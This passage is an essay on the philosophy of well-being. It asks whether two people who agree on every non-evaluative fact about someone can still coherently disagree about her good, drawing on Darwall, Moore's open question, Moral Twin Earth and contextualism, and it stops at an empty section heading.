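# Does agreement on all the non-evaluative facts about a person settle what is good for them?

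## What would it mean to agree on every fact about a person and still disagree about their good?

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers also call it welfare, a person's good, or prudential value, and most of their work on it concerns whether it consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, friendship and knowledge, or some mixture of these. They have given less attention to how judgements about well-being relate to the ordinary facts about a person. Suppose that two people know all the ordinary facts about a third, including her circumstances, feelings, wishes and prospects, and still disagree about whether her life is going well. It is not obvious whether this can happen or, if it can, what they disagree about and whether one of them has to be wrong.

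### What "good for" means

The word "good" has several uses in English, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives an example of each. A good knife is good as knives go. "It is good that you came" is a claim about goodness, but not about what is good for a particular person. "It is good for him to talk to her" is normally a claim about his welfare, and disputes about a person's good are over claims of this form.

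What is good for a person can differ from what is morally good and from what is useful to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone who donates money to a development charity. The donation may be morally good and may benefit its recipients, but whether it was good for the donor is still an open question. Aristotle thought that acting virtuously advances one's own good, but he had to argue for that, which would have been unnecessary if "morally good" and "good for the person who does it" meant the same thing.

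In everyday English, "well-being" tends to suggest health. Philosophers use it more broadly, for how well a person's life goes. Health is plausibly part of that, but a healthy person can still be lonely or in despair. "Happiness" is also close, but people mostly use it for a feeling of contentment, and philosophers dispute whether contentment is all that matters. "Good for" here means good for the person in itself, not only through its effects. A pay rise is good for most people because of what it buys, so two people who disagree about its benefits are usually making different predictions.

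At the start of the twentieth century, G. E. Moore thought the notion of something being good for someone was confused. He argued that someone who calls pleasure "good for me" can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that he gets it, so "for me" adds nothing. The standard reply is that this argument assumes its conclusion, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement. Most people who write about well-being accept this reply, though Moore's objection still has defenders.

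Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that what is good for a person differs from what that person values. His plainest evidence is self-sacrifice, in which people pursue things they care about even when doing so leaves them worse off. A parent may work for something that will succeed, if at all, only decades after the parent's death. If realising one's values were the same as benefiting, pursuing them could never leave one worse off on balance, and self-sacrifice could come only from weakness of will.

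### Which facts the two people agree on

A non-evaluative fact is one that a speaker can state without saying that anything is good, bad, reasonable or required. Suppose Lena has been offered two jobs. The salary and the length of the commute for each are non-evaluative facts. Everything about her mind is non-evaluative too, though this is less obvious. Someone can report how much she would enjoy each job, what she wants from her work, what she would regret at sixty, and which things she values and how strongly, without judging any of it. For example, "Lena thinks ambition matters more than comfort" describes Lena, and a speaker who thinks comfort matters more can accept the sentence as readily as one who agrees with her.

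This makes the imagined agreement very demanding. The two people know Lena equally well, and as well as anyone could. Besides the external facts, they know how she would feel and what she would want in circumstances that will never arise.

The list of agreed facts can't include "Post B would be better for Lena", because agreeing on the list would then end the dispute by stipulation. Some words that seem purely descriptive can also be evaluative. "Lena is healthy" can go on the list if "healthy" means that certain measurements fall within a certain range, but not if it means that her body is working as it ought to. "What a reasonable person would want in her place" is also evaluative, at least where "reasonable" is a term of praise. The line between facts and evaluations is not perfectly sharp, and part of the difficulty is that people can believe they have agreed on just the facts when they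 have also agreed, or failed to agree, on some of the evaluation.

Suppose one friend thinks post B would make Lena lonely and the other does not. Finding out more could end their dispute. Residual disagreement, by contrast, is disagreement about a person's good that remains when both sides agree on every non-evaluative fact. This is an idealisation, since no two people have ever known that much about a third. It lets us ask whether people could still disagree about someone's good if neither were ignorant of any of these facts. Darwall claims they could, and he rests an argument about the concept of welfare on that claim.

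### Four kinds of theory

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and J. S. Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could be better than any amount of a cruder pleasure. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person whatever experiences she most wanted without her knowing she was attached to it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and it is hard to explain why it would be one if experience is all that counts.

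On a desire theory, what is good for someone is getting what she wants. Someone on the experience machine who wanted to write a great novel has not written one, so the theory gives the verdict Nozick wanted. The simplest version counts whatever a person wants at the moment, so it gives the wrong answer when someone wants something terrible in a fit of anger. Later versions count desires over a whole life, or the desires a person would have if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. Barrett (2025) proposes counting only what a person desires for her own sake, which would exclude many of the desires that lead people to sacrifice themselves.

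Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people and do not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics find this elitist because it seems to allow that something could be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the things on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them.

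Perfectionists hold that things are good for us because they perfect human nature. If acquiring knowledge belongs to human nature, knowledge is part of a person's good. A perfectionist's list of goods may look just like an objective-list theorist's, and the usual classification groups the two theories together, but perfectionism adds a reason why the items are on the list.

Which things are good for people is a separate question from what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that Lena's pleasant evenings are good for her, but the hedonist would say this is because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist would say it is because she wants them. These kinds of theory can also overlap. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends the view that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for her, which draws on both hedonism and theories based on attitudes.

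Philosophers have not reached a consensus on these views. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 967 of them answered the question on well-being. Of these, 53 per cent accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19 per cent desire satisfaction, and 13 per cent hedonism or a closely related view. A quarter gave some other answer, and respondents could endorse more than one answer.

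### Lena's two posts

In post A, Lena's average enjoyment would be 8 out of 10, and she would achieve 4 of her 10 main aims in life. In post B, her average enjoyment would be 6, and she would achieve 7 of those aims. The posts are alike in every other way that might matter to her well-being, and everyone accepts these figures.

A hedonist says post A is better for Lena. A desire theorist who measures what Lena wants by the ten aims says post B is. Neither has overlooked anything. The hedonist knows about the aims but thinks achieving them benefits Lena only through the pleasure it brings, which the enjoyment figures already include. The desire theorist knows how much Lena would enjoy herself in post A but thinks enjoyment matters to the extent that she wants it.

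Two people can share a theory of what is good for someone, agree on all the facts, and still disagree about that person's good. Suppose they both accept a list of two goods, enjoyment and the achievement of one's aims. A has 8 points of enjoyment and 4 of achievement, while B has 6 and 7. The first person gives enjoyment three times the weight of achievement, so A scores 3 × 8 + 4 = 28 and B scores 3 × 6 + 7 = 25. The second weighs them equally, so A scores 12 and B scores 13, which reverses the ranking.

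| How the judge scores a post | Post A | Post B | Better for Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment only | 8 | 6 | A |
| Aims achieved only | 4 | 7 | B |
| Enjoyment weighted 3 to 1 | 28 | 25 | A |
| Equal weights | 12 | 13 | B |

If *w* is the weight of enjoyment relative to aims, A scores 8*w* + 4 and B scores 6*w* + 7, so A scores higher when *w* is greater than 1.5. The figures for the two posts do not include the value of *w*. Lena's own priorities are a natural source for it, and they are among the agreed facts. But someone can accept that Lena weighs enjoyment twice as heavily as achievement and still doubt that this is the right weight to use in judging what is good for her.

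The numbers are artificial, since nobody can measure enjoyment and achievement in a common unit. T. M. Scanlon doubted that there would ever be a theory of how the different goods in a life compare, because so much depends on context. Yet people do compare them, for instance when they decide whether a well-paid job is worth living far from friends and family. Without exact figures, the two judges' weights would be vaguer, but they would still differ.

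The dispute is also not about what Lena ought to do, all things considered. If she would save lives in post B, the hedonist might think that she ought to take B but that A would still be better for her.

### Three ways for facts to settle a question

"Settle" could mean at least three things, and whether the facts about Lena settle which post is better for her depends on which one we mean.

Facts settle a question conceptually when they entail the answer through the meaning of the words. If Lena's sister has a son, Lena is an aunt, and anyone who accepts the first claim but denies the second has misunderstood something. "She would enjoy A more" does not seem to entail "A would be better for her" in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, David Hume's point about "is" and "ought" is that a person who infers from someone's pain that something bad is happening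 relies on a further premise, that pain is bad. Moore's test for such cases, which philosophers call the open question argument, is whether a person who understands the words could grant that a thing is pleasant and still intelligibly wonder whether it is good. If so, the meaning of the words has not settled the question.

Facts settle a question metaphysically when they make the answer true, regardless of what anyone thinks or takes the words to mean. Someone can know that a glass contains water and still sensibly wonder whether it contains H₂O, but because water is H₂O, the fact that the glass contains water makes the answer yes. If hedonism is correct, Lena's greater enjoyment makes A better for her in this way, even though the desire theorist understands every word of that claim and denies it. Supervenience, the claim that well-being cannot differ without some difference in the non-evaluative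 facts, concerns this metaphysical sense of settling.

Facts settle a question rationally when they would bring every competent reasoner to the same answer. In ethics generally, philosophers worry about what entitles either of two people to their conclusion if they are equally informed, intelligent, concerned and sensitive but reach opposite ones. They also disagree about whether this could happen without one of the two having reasoned badly. A PhilPapers survey question, which was not limited to ethics, was whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Of those who answered, 70 per cent accepted or leaned towards yes, and 19 per cent no.

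If the facts settled Lena's case conceptually, they would more or less settle it in the other two senses too, because an entailment guarantees its conclusion and a competent reasoner can follow it. But the facts could settle her case in another sense without settling it conceptually. Hedonism, for example, might be true but not true by definition. The facts would then make A better for Lena, but a desire theorist who denied this would not be contradicting herself. Whether she had made some other error in reasoning would be a separate question. So a philosopher can answer yes in one sense and no in another without being evasive.

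### Metaethics and its main positions

Metaethics steps back from disputes about what is right or good and asks what such disputes presuppose: what evaluative words mean, whether there are facts for them to describe, and how anyone could know those facts. It began with morality, but its questions carry over to well-being. Hedonism is a view about which things are good for people. A metaethical view is about what it is for something to be good for a person, or what someone is doing in judging that it is. The main families, as applied to well-being, are these:

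- Naturalist realists hold that some claims about a person's good are true independently of the judge's attitudes, and that these truths are natural facts like any others.
- Non-naturalist realists agree that there are such truths but hold that they go beyond anything natural science deals in.
- Constructivists, and others who make value depend on minds, hold that there are facts about a person's good and that someone's attitudes or reasoning make them what they are.
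- Expressivists hold that a judgement about a person's good expresses a practical attitude, such as a plan or a preference, and does not describe a further fact.
- Error theorists hold that such judgements do claim to state facts, and that no such facts exist.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines moral realism by two claims: people who make moral judgements purport to report facts, and there are such facts to report. Expressivists reject the first claim. Error theorists accept it but deny that the facts exist. The PhilPapers figures for morality are 32 per cent for naturalist realism, 27 for non-naturalism, 21 for constructivism, 11 for expressivism and 5 for error theory. These figures may not apply to well-being, since a philosopher could be a realist about morality but not about well-being, or the reverse.

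Darwall's own proposal, the rational care theory, is that what is good for someone is what one should want for her in so far as one cares for her. This is an account of the concept of a person's good. It leaves open what "should" amounts to, so it is compatible with more than one of the positions above. Brown (2025) combines it with expressivism in *How to Be a Prudential Expressivist*.

A metaethical position does not dictate a theory of well-being, nor does a theory of well-being dictate a metaethical position. A desire theory is a form of subjectivism about well-being, the view that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. A desire theorist can still be a realist, because on her view Lena's attitudes make B better for Lena, whatever the attitudes of the person judging. A hedonist can be an expressivist, and regard the claim that only pleasure is good for people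 as the expression of a practical attitude. Lena's two friends might therefore share a metaethics while disagreeing about which post is better for her, and two hedonists who both favour A might hold different metaethical views.

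## Is such a disagreement coherent?

One of Lena's friends thinks post A is better for her, and the other thinks post B is. Neither seems to misunderstand the words "better for her", but one of them could be confused without it showing, so the appearance needs some support. Their disagreement is coherent if each can hold their view, true or false, without contradicting themselves or misunderstanding what "good for" means.

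### The novelist who sold twelve copies

Darwall uses an example about a novelist to argue that such disagreements are coherent. The novelist takes pleasure in believing that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him know all this and agree about everything else, but they disagree about whether the pleasant false belief is good for him.

Darwall adds "other things being equal", which keeps the effects of the belief out of the dispute. If the novelist gave up his day job because of his imaginary sales, both friends would say the belief had harmed him. So suppose he never acts on it and never learns that it is false. One friend thinks he is slightly better off for the pleasure. The other thinks a writer gains nothing from readers who don't exist, however much he enjoys thinking about them. Both friends care about him, so we can't explain the dispute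 by saying that one is indifferent to how he fares.

Darwall wants to draw a conclusion about the concept of welfare, and he gets there by comparing welfare with truth. Beliefs ought to be true, and someone who cares for a person ought to be guided by that person's good, so truth and welfare each set a standard for an attitude. But the concept of truth is not itself normative. Two people who agree that it is raining can't coherently disagree about whether it is true that it is raining. If welfare were like truth in this respect, two friends who agreed on all the non-normative facts would have nothing left to disagree about. Darwall thinks they would. His argument can be set out in five lines:

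1. Two people who care about the novelist can agree on every non-normative fact about him and his belief, and still coherently disagree about whether the belief is good for him.
2. If the concept of being good for someone were non-normative, people who agreed on every non-normative fact could not coherently disagree about what is good for him.
3. So the concept is normative.
4. The only plausible thing left for the two people to disagree about is whether the belief is something to want for the novelist's sake.
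5. So the concept of what is good for him is the concept of what one should want for him for his sake.

Darwall uses premise 2 to infer from the coherence of such a disagreement that it involves a normative concept. Lines 4 and 5 lead to his rational care theory, but a reader could accept the first three lines without accepting these. Darwall is tentative about premise 1, writing that such a disagreement "seems possible". He uses the example of the novelist to make it seem so.

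On one reading, premise 2 is trivial. If "good for him" is a non-normative concept, then whether the belief is good for the novelist is a non-normative question, and the friends have by stipulation agreed on the answers to all such questions. The difficulty is then with premise 1. Someone who thinks that welfare is a non-normative matter will say that the friends have not agreed on every non-normative fact, because they are still arguing about one of them.

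When Darwall describes the novelist, he says only that the two people agree "about everything else". This weaker condition makes premise 1 much easier to accept, but premise 2 must then mean that people who agree on all the *other* non-normative facts can't coherently disagree about the one that remains. This is a substantial claim, and Darwall's comparison with truth doesn't establish it, because truth is an unusually easy case. Once people agree that it is raining, it follows immediately that "it is raining" is true. Many non-normative concepts are not tied so closely to the underlying facts.

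### Moore's open question, asked about "good for"

Moore used the open question argument against every attempt to define goodness in natural terms. He argued that whatever natural description a thing fits, a competent speaker can still ask whether it is good. Ridge (2024), in *Normativity, prudence and welfare*, contrasts such questions with asking whether a closed two-dimensional figure with three sides is a triangle, which nobody who understands the word "triangle" would seriously wonder about.

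The test is easy to apply to a person's good. The novelist enjoys his belief, but is it good for him? Lena would choose Post B if she knew all the facts, but would it be better for her? Learning Greek would develop a student's capacities, but would it benefit her? Hedonists, desire theorists and perfectionists each think one of these questions has an obvious answer. But even a hedonist who is certain that the novelist benefits can see that someone who asks the first question understands the words.

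If one person can wonder whether a pleasant belief is good for the novelist, two people can disagree about it, so Darwall's disagreement is closely related to Moore's question. Darwall's version is more general, because Moore has to test one description at a time and there will always be another he hasn't tested, whereas Darwall's two friends agree on all the facts together. The drawback is that our sense that they could still disagree is an extrapolation from people who know far less.

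A question can also seem open when it is not. Someone who knows what "prime" means can still wonder whether 221 is prime, although the meaning of the word settles that it isn't (it is 13 × 17). Ridge notes that sympathetic readers therefore treat Moore's argument as an inference to the best explanation. Competent speakers keep finding the question open for one proposed definition after another, and the best explanation is that it really is open. This is evidence rather than proof, since the right definition might be one that nobody has thought of. But a short calculation shows that 221 isn't prime, and no hedonist has produced a comparable demonstration for pleasure.

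The standard reply to Moore is that an open question shows at most that there are two concepts, not that there are two properties. Being good for someone might simply be being pleasant for them, even if "good for" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, just as water is H₂O even though "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning.

This reply does little to undermine Darwall's conclusion, which is about the concept of what is good for someone. But it leaves open the possibility that the non-evaluative facts metaphysically settle what is good for the novelist, and so that one of the novelist's friends is wrong.

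### Two communities and Moral Twin Earth

The novelist's friends speak the same language and may well have grown up with similar ideas about how to live. In *Taking Prudence Seriously*, Fletcher asks whether people with much less in common could still disagree about a person's good. He imagines two communities. In the first, people advise those they love to develop their capacities only if doing so will bring them the most enjoyment, and they envy whoever has the most pleasure. In the second, people advise those they love to seek only pleasures connected with the fullest development and exercise of their capacities. They envy people who have developed their capacities most, even when they know those people's lives are less pleasant.

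Suppose a member of each community meets the same young woman, who is deciding whether to give up demanding musical training she doesn't much enjoy. The first says giving it up would be good for her, and the second says it would be bad for her. Fletcher thinks that people like these are not talking past each other and that both are competent with the concept of a person's good.

He models the case on a thought experiment about moral words, which was modelled on one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet where the liquid people call "water" is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same there. Putnam thought they would conclude that it meant something else once they learned about XYZ. An Earthling who says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling who says "water is not H₂O" would both be right, because they are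 talking about different liquids.

Some realists think that moral words work much like words for natural kinds such as water. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this view to David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton. In one version, "right" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word. Suppose that on Earth this property is producing the most happiness, and that on Moral Twin Earth it is something else, such as conforming to certain duties. The theory then implies that "right" means different things on the two planets. An Earthling who calls an act right and a Twin Earthling who says it is not right would both be speaking truly, just as they were about water.

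Horgan and Timmons think this description is wrong. People on both planets use the word to evaluate actions, persons and institutions, and it is natural to say that they disagree about which acts are right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the causal theory is false of moral words, even if it works for "water".

The same reasoning applies to Fletcher's communities. Pleasure regulates the use of "good for" in the first community, and the development of capacities regulates it in the second. On a causal theory, the two advisers are therefore making compatible claims about the young musician. But one is telling her to stop and the other to continue, and each would think the other had given her bad advice. If they are disagreeing about what is good for her, they must be talking about the same thing, even though their words track different properties. They probably share a subject because of the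 role "good for" plays in each community, where people use it to advise those they love and to decide whose life to envy.

However, an argument about "right" may not apply to every theory of "good for". On a response-dependent theory, a thing has value because of how people respond to it, much as something might count as red because of how it looks to normal observers. Sean Holland extended the Moral Twin Earth argument to such theories. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that Holland's extension fails when the theory concerns more basic notions such as harm and benefit. Being good for someone is very close to benefiting them, so a response-dependent theory of well-being might survive even if the corresponding theory of moral value does not.

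Some critics accept the consequence that Horgan and Timmons find implausible. As *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) explains, they advise realists to say that the inhabitants of the two planets do not disagree, even if intuition suggests that they do. In Fletcher's case, the two advisers would then contradict each other about what the musician should do but not about what is good for her. This view is possible, but it makes the word "good" seem like a distraction from the advisers' actual disagreement.

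### Can anyone judge what a word means in an imaginary language?

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) raises a more basic doubt. She grants, for the sake of argument, that people have the intuitions Horgan and Timmons describe, but denies that those intuitions are evidence about the meaning of moral words. Linguists rely on competent speakers' judgements about their own language. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, by stipulation, speak a language that none of us knows. We therefore have no competence with their word "right" to draw on when we judge that it means the same as ours.

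Dowell also notices that the usual description of the case seems to beg the question. If the people on Moral Twin Earth use "the word 'right'", and this means our word, then we have already assumed that they mean the same by it as we do. She repairs the example by giving them a word "R", which plays much the same role in their lives as "right" plays in ours. We then have to ask whether someone who says an act is "not R" disagrees with someone who says it is right.

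Fletcher's example needs the same change. He describes his communities as having different theories of prudential value, which already assumes that their theories are about the same thing. If we say only that the second community uses a word "G" when advising people they love and deciding whom to envy, it still seems natural to translate "G" as "good for". But the translation is now a hypothesis about a foreign language, and Dowell would say that the fact that it seems natural to us is not evidence for it.

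Philosophers usually defend these judgements by comparing them to Putnam's. If intuitions about "water" on Twin Earth count as evidence, they argue, intuitions about "right" on Moral Twin Earth should too. Dowell replies that this shows only that the moral judgements are evidence if Putnam's are, and still leaves unexplained why judgements like Putnam's are evidence. The familiar explanation is that competent speakers implicitly know what determines which things a word applies to in any environment, so they can tell from a description of an imaginary environment what the word applies to there. Dowell thinks this requires speakers to know far more than is consistent with what is known about how people learn language.

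If Dowell is right, we can learn little about the meaning of "good for" from Fletcher's two communities. Darwall's novelist is better evidence, because his two friends speak English, and English speakers are competent to judge whether someone can say "he enjoys believing it, but it isn't good for him" without misusing the words. The coherence of disagreement between people who share a language therefore doesn't depend on Moral Twin Earth.

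It may also be possible to keep much of the force of the two-communities example without comparing languages. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, imagines someone recovering from a spaceship crash who learns that he comes from a planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral concepts. It still seems to him wrong to push a man off a bridge to save others. He wonders whether the facts about his planet's usage settle the matter, and he is asking what to think in his own terms.

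*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related point that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right in our sense and in theirs still has to decide which sense to go by when she acts, and that the semantics of natural language doesn't settle this choice. Similarly, a mother might know that leaving the musical training would be "good for" her daughter as the first community uses the words and "bad for" her as the second uses them, and still have to work out what to want for her daughter. This suggests that some disagreement would remain even if Dowell were right about the semantics, though it might be about what to want rather than what a word applies to.

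### Disputes about genre

While Moral Twin Earth concerns whether people are talking about the same subject, Jonas Olson objects to Darwall's next step, the inference from coherent disagreement to a normative concept. According to Fletcher, Olson argued in his review of Darwall's book (*Welfare and Rational Care, by Stephen Darwall*, 2006) that the same pattern of disagreement appears in non-normative areas, such as judgements about genre.

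Suppose two people who have seen a film many times agree about its plot, lighting, date and influences, and about what its director intended. One says it is a film noir, and the other says it is a melodrama with dark photography. Neither seems to be contradicting herself or misunderstanding the words, but "it is a film noir" implies nothing about what anyone should do, want or feel. If this disagreement is possible, then the fact that people can coherently disagree about whether a concept applies while agreeing about everything else doesn't show that the concept is normative. This is a counterexample to premise 2 on its less trivial reading.

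A defender of Darwall could reply that the dispute about the film is shallow. The two viewers might discover that one classifies films by mood and the other by plot, and lose interest. The novelist's friends can't drop the matter so easily, because each still has to decide whether to be glad for him. This difference supports Darwall's suggestion that the friends disagree about what to want for the novelist's sake. But the support comes from the connection between a person's good and what people who care about him should want, not from the mere fact that the friends can coherently disagree.

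Fletcher concedes to Olson that the pattern of disagreement is not enough to make a kind of judgement normative, and treats it as one of four marks that jointly provide evidence of normativity. Ridge denies that welfare is a normative concept in the relevant sense, but he regards the pattern as one of the best arguments against his view and accepts that he has to explain it. Both therefore think the disagreement needs explaining, though they draw opposite conclusions from it. Olson's objection does not challenge premise 1 either. If anything, the film example makes it easier to believe that two people can agree on everything else and coherently differ over one remaining judgement.

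### Hedgehogs, agony and the limits of coherence

If people could call anything at all "good for" someone without misusing the words, it would be hard to say what subject they were all talking about. Fletcher thinks there may be limits, though generous ones. He takes an example from Philippa Foot, who in 1958 discussed the idea of someone thinking it morally wrong to look at hedgehogs in the light of the moon. Fletcher tentatively suggests that nobody could coherently hold the counterpart view about well-being, that looking at hedgehogs by moonlight is the only thing that is good for anyone.

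Someone who makes Fletcher's claim thinks that looking at a hedgehog by moonlight is good for people in itself, and that pleasure and friendship are not. This is stranger than saying that many people would enjoy watching a hedgehog at night, and that their enjoyment would be good for them, as a hedonist would. If the person making Fletcher's claim explained that hedgehogs are sacred and that to look at one by moonlight is to be close to God, we would begin to understand him. But he would then be saying that closeness to God is what benefits people, which is a familiar view. If he had no such explanation, we might reasonably suspect that he meant something different by "good for" than the rest of us do.

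The claim that agony is good for someone in itself seems to break a similar limit. Many similar claims are intelligible, such as the claim that painful exercise can be good for a runner because of its effects. Fletcher describes a man, Colin, who grew up in a cult and wants to suffer because he believes his torment is necessary for the sake of humanity. Colin thinks his suffering is worth undergoing, but he doesn't have to think it is good for him. He may see it as a sacrifice, which it can be only if it leaves him worse off.

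Ridge lists some platitudes that might belong to the concept of welfare, including that more pain makes a person's welfare lower, other things being equal. If this is part of what the word means, a speaker who says that agony is good for someone in itself has made a conceptual mistake, like someone who denies that a woman whose sister has a son is an aunt. Or the speaker may understand the word and have said something so obviously false that we struggle to imagine anyone believing it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because we would be equally baffled either way.

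Desire theories give some reason to prefer the second explanation. If a man wanted agony for its own sake, the simplest desire theory would imply that getting it was good for him. Critics may reject the theory for this reason, but it would be odd to accuse its defenders of not knowing what "good for" means.

Error theorists raise a different problem, because they deny that anything is bad for people, including agony. If agony is bad for people by definition, error theorists are simply confused. Ridge describes a parallel debate about morality, in which Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that it is a conceptual truth that killing a fellow person for recreation is wrong. Their opponents reply that this dismisses too quickly those who think that nothing is wrong. They think the conceptual truth is at most that if anything is wrong, killing for recreation is. The corresponding claim about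 well-being would be that if anything is bad for people, agony is, which an error theorist could accept.

Ridge's list also includes the platitude that more pleasure increases a person's welfare, other things being equal. This is a problem for the novelist example, because his pleasure comes from a false belief that, according to one of his friends, does nothing for him, other things being equal. If the platitude is a conceptual truth, she seems to have contradicted herself, and premise 1 has lost its example. She could reply in two ways. She can say that the pleasure is good for him but the belief is not, which leaves very little disagreement between her and the other friend. Or she can say that other things are not equal when a pleasure rests on an illusion, which makes the platitude too loose to settle the case. The second reply seems better, because people who reject life on the experience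 machine say something similar about its pleasures, and nobody accuses them of misusing words.

Any limits are unlikely to settle which of Lena's two posts is better for her. They might exclude a judge who counted her enjoyment *against* a post. But the meaning of "good for" seems to allow both a friend who gives her enjoyment more weight than her aims and one who gives them equal weight.

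## Could the disagreement be a hidden dispute about facts or words?

Even if people can coherently disagree about what is good for someone after agreeing on the facts, many disputes that look like this may actually be about facts or words. The two people may expect different things to happen, or they may use "good for" in different senses. In either case, clearing up the difference would end the disagreement.

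### Removing the factual differences

Darwall stipulates that his novelist never learns how few copies he has sold. In real life, the novelist's friends might disagree about whether he will find out. Suppose two friends are both hedonists. They agree that believing he has sold 10,000 copies will bring him 20 units of pleasure over his lifetime, and that discovering the truth would reduce his lifetime pleasure by 50. One friend puts the chance of discovery at 10 per cent, so she expects the belief to leave him better off by 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 15. The other puts it at 60 per cent, so she expects it to leave him worse off, since 20 − 0.6 × 50 = −10. They disagree about whether the belief is good for him only because they disagree about how likely he is to discover the truth.

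The friends can find such differences by asking each other whether they would change their minds if the fact turned out the other way. If the second friend would happily leave him with his belief so long as he never found out, her objection was based on a prediction that he would. If she would still object, they can rule out discovery as the explanation. They can then ask the same question about other predictions she might be making, such as that his contentment will wear off in a month, or that he will stop trying to write better because he believes he has readers.

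The friends may agree on a fact and still disagree about whether it matters. Both may know that the novelist would be mortified to learn his real sales. This is true of him now, even if he never learns them. One friend may take it to show that he wants readers, and not just the feeling of having them, so the belief gives him nothing he wants. The other may answer that mortification he never feels can't make his life any worse. Learning more about how he would react wouldn't settle their disagreement.

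This procedure can't prove that no factual difference is left. There is always another fact to check, and someone who says she accepts that the novelist will never find out may still half expect him to. But an overlooked fact can explain a dispute only if learning it would change at least one side's verdict. In Lena's case we can say in advance that no further fact would, because the hedonist and the desire theorist already have the only figures that matter to them. A new fact might persuade one of them to give up her theory, but she would then have changed her mind about what matters.

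### Does "well-being" mean different things to a doctor and a friend?

Even if the friends agree on the facts, they might be using words differently. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova argues in *Is there a single concept of well-being?* that the standard for well-being varies with the setting. A development economist, a doctor and a good friend in a heart-to-heart conversation each use a different standard. Her view is a form of contextualism, on which the meaning of a sentence about well-being depends partly on who says it, to whom and for what purpose. This is a stronger claim than that different things benefit people in different circumstances, which could be true even if "well-being" had a single meaning.

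Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, discusses Alexandrova's main example, a woman called Masha. When Masha, heavily pregnant, falls on some ice, a passer-by asks how she is doing. He judges that she is doing well provided she isn't in terrible pain and can get home. A close friend who asks the same question wants to know whether Masha is depressed and whether she is fulfilling her hopes, and concludes that she isn't doing well. A social worker checking on Masha as a new parent sees that she has money and people to rely on, and concludes that she is doing well. Alexandrova thinks these cases differ both in how much of a good Masha needs to count as doing well and in which goods count at all.

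Fletcher accepts the first kind of variation. A visitor may tell a patient that she is "doing really well" a few days after a serious accident, meaning well for someone who has just had one. "Tall" works the same way. The height a person needs to count as tall depends on who they are being compared with, but this doesn't mean that there are several kinds of height.

Fletcher rejects the second kind. If the passer-by and the friend were ascribing different properties to Masha, the friend could respond to "Masha is doing OK" with "Yes, and she isn't doing OK." Nobody would say this. The friend would say no, Masha is lonely and her partner has just lost a job, and the passer-by would explain that he only meant physically. Fletcher concludes that both are talking about well-being, and that the passer-by was talking loosely about one aspect of it. The social worker is also talking loosely, because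 her job is to check that Masha has things that usually lead to well-being. An electrician who has checked only the wiring might similarly say that a flat is safe.

Hawkins (2019) points out that "good", "well", "okay" and "fine" serve many purposes in English, and that we often need the context to tell whether a speaker is talking about well-being or some other kind of value. On this view, using "okay" differently in different settings doesn't show that people have different concepts of well-being.

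Fletcher's explanation fits the conversation about Masha better, because the passer-by qualifies what he said as soon as the friend objects. Alexandrova allows that all talk of well-being may have some common core. Even if her contextualism is right, it would explain why a doctor and a friend reach different verdicts about Masha, but not why Lena's two friends disagree. They are having a single conversation, for a single purpose, about how well her life as a whole would go in each post, so if they mean different things by "better for her", the setting isn't the reason.

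### "Good for" and the ends that things promote

Stephen Finlay gives a more general account of how context affects evaluative words. On his end-relational view, to call something good is to say that it promotes some end, and context determines which end. For example, oil is good for an engine because it helps the engine run smoothly. Brown reports in *A Plea for Prudence* that Fletcher adopts this kind of account for "good for". On this account, something is good for a person if it promotes the relevant outcome, which is the person's well-being unless the context suggests otherwise. So Fletcher accepts that context affects what "good for" means but denies that there are many kinds of well-being.

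On this account, Lena's friends could be misunderstanding each other if they had different ends in mind. One would mean that post A promotes her enjoyment and the other that post B promotes her aims, and both would be right. But then they should be satisfied once each had said which end they meant. It seems more likely that one of them would still ask, "I know A is better for her enjoyment, but which is better for *her*?"

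If they both have Lena's well-being in mind as the end, they are talking about the same thing, but the account doesn't help us understand their disagreement. They then disagree about which post promotes her well-being because they disagree about what her well-being consists in. Brown makes a similar complaint about Fletcher's use of the account. He thinks the account explains many uses of "good for" within a single framework but doesn't explain what distinguishes talk about a person's good from other evaluative talk.

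Fletcher also discusses Steve Campbell, who thinks that philosophers may be talking past each other even in the same setting. When we reward or punish people, we seem to connect benefits and harms with their own attitudes. But we can also pity a habitual liar who is proud of her skill, which suggests that something can be bad for a person whatever her attitude to it. Campbell infers that we have more than one concept of well-being. This could explain the dispute about the novelist, if one friend is asking whether it is kind to leave him with his belief and the other whether his situation is enviable.

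Fletcher replies that the two ideas don't conflict. Someone can take revenge by blocking a job offer that the victim never hears about, so a person can be harmed without having any feelings about the harm. And even if some parts of well-being depend on a person's attitudes, other parts may not. This weakens Campbell's general argument, but a particular pair of people might still be using the word for different things, and we need a way to tell whether they are.

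### Banning the disputed word

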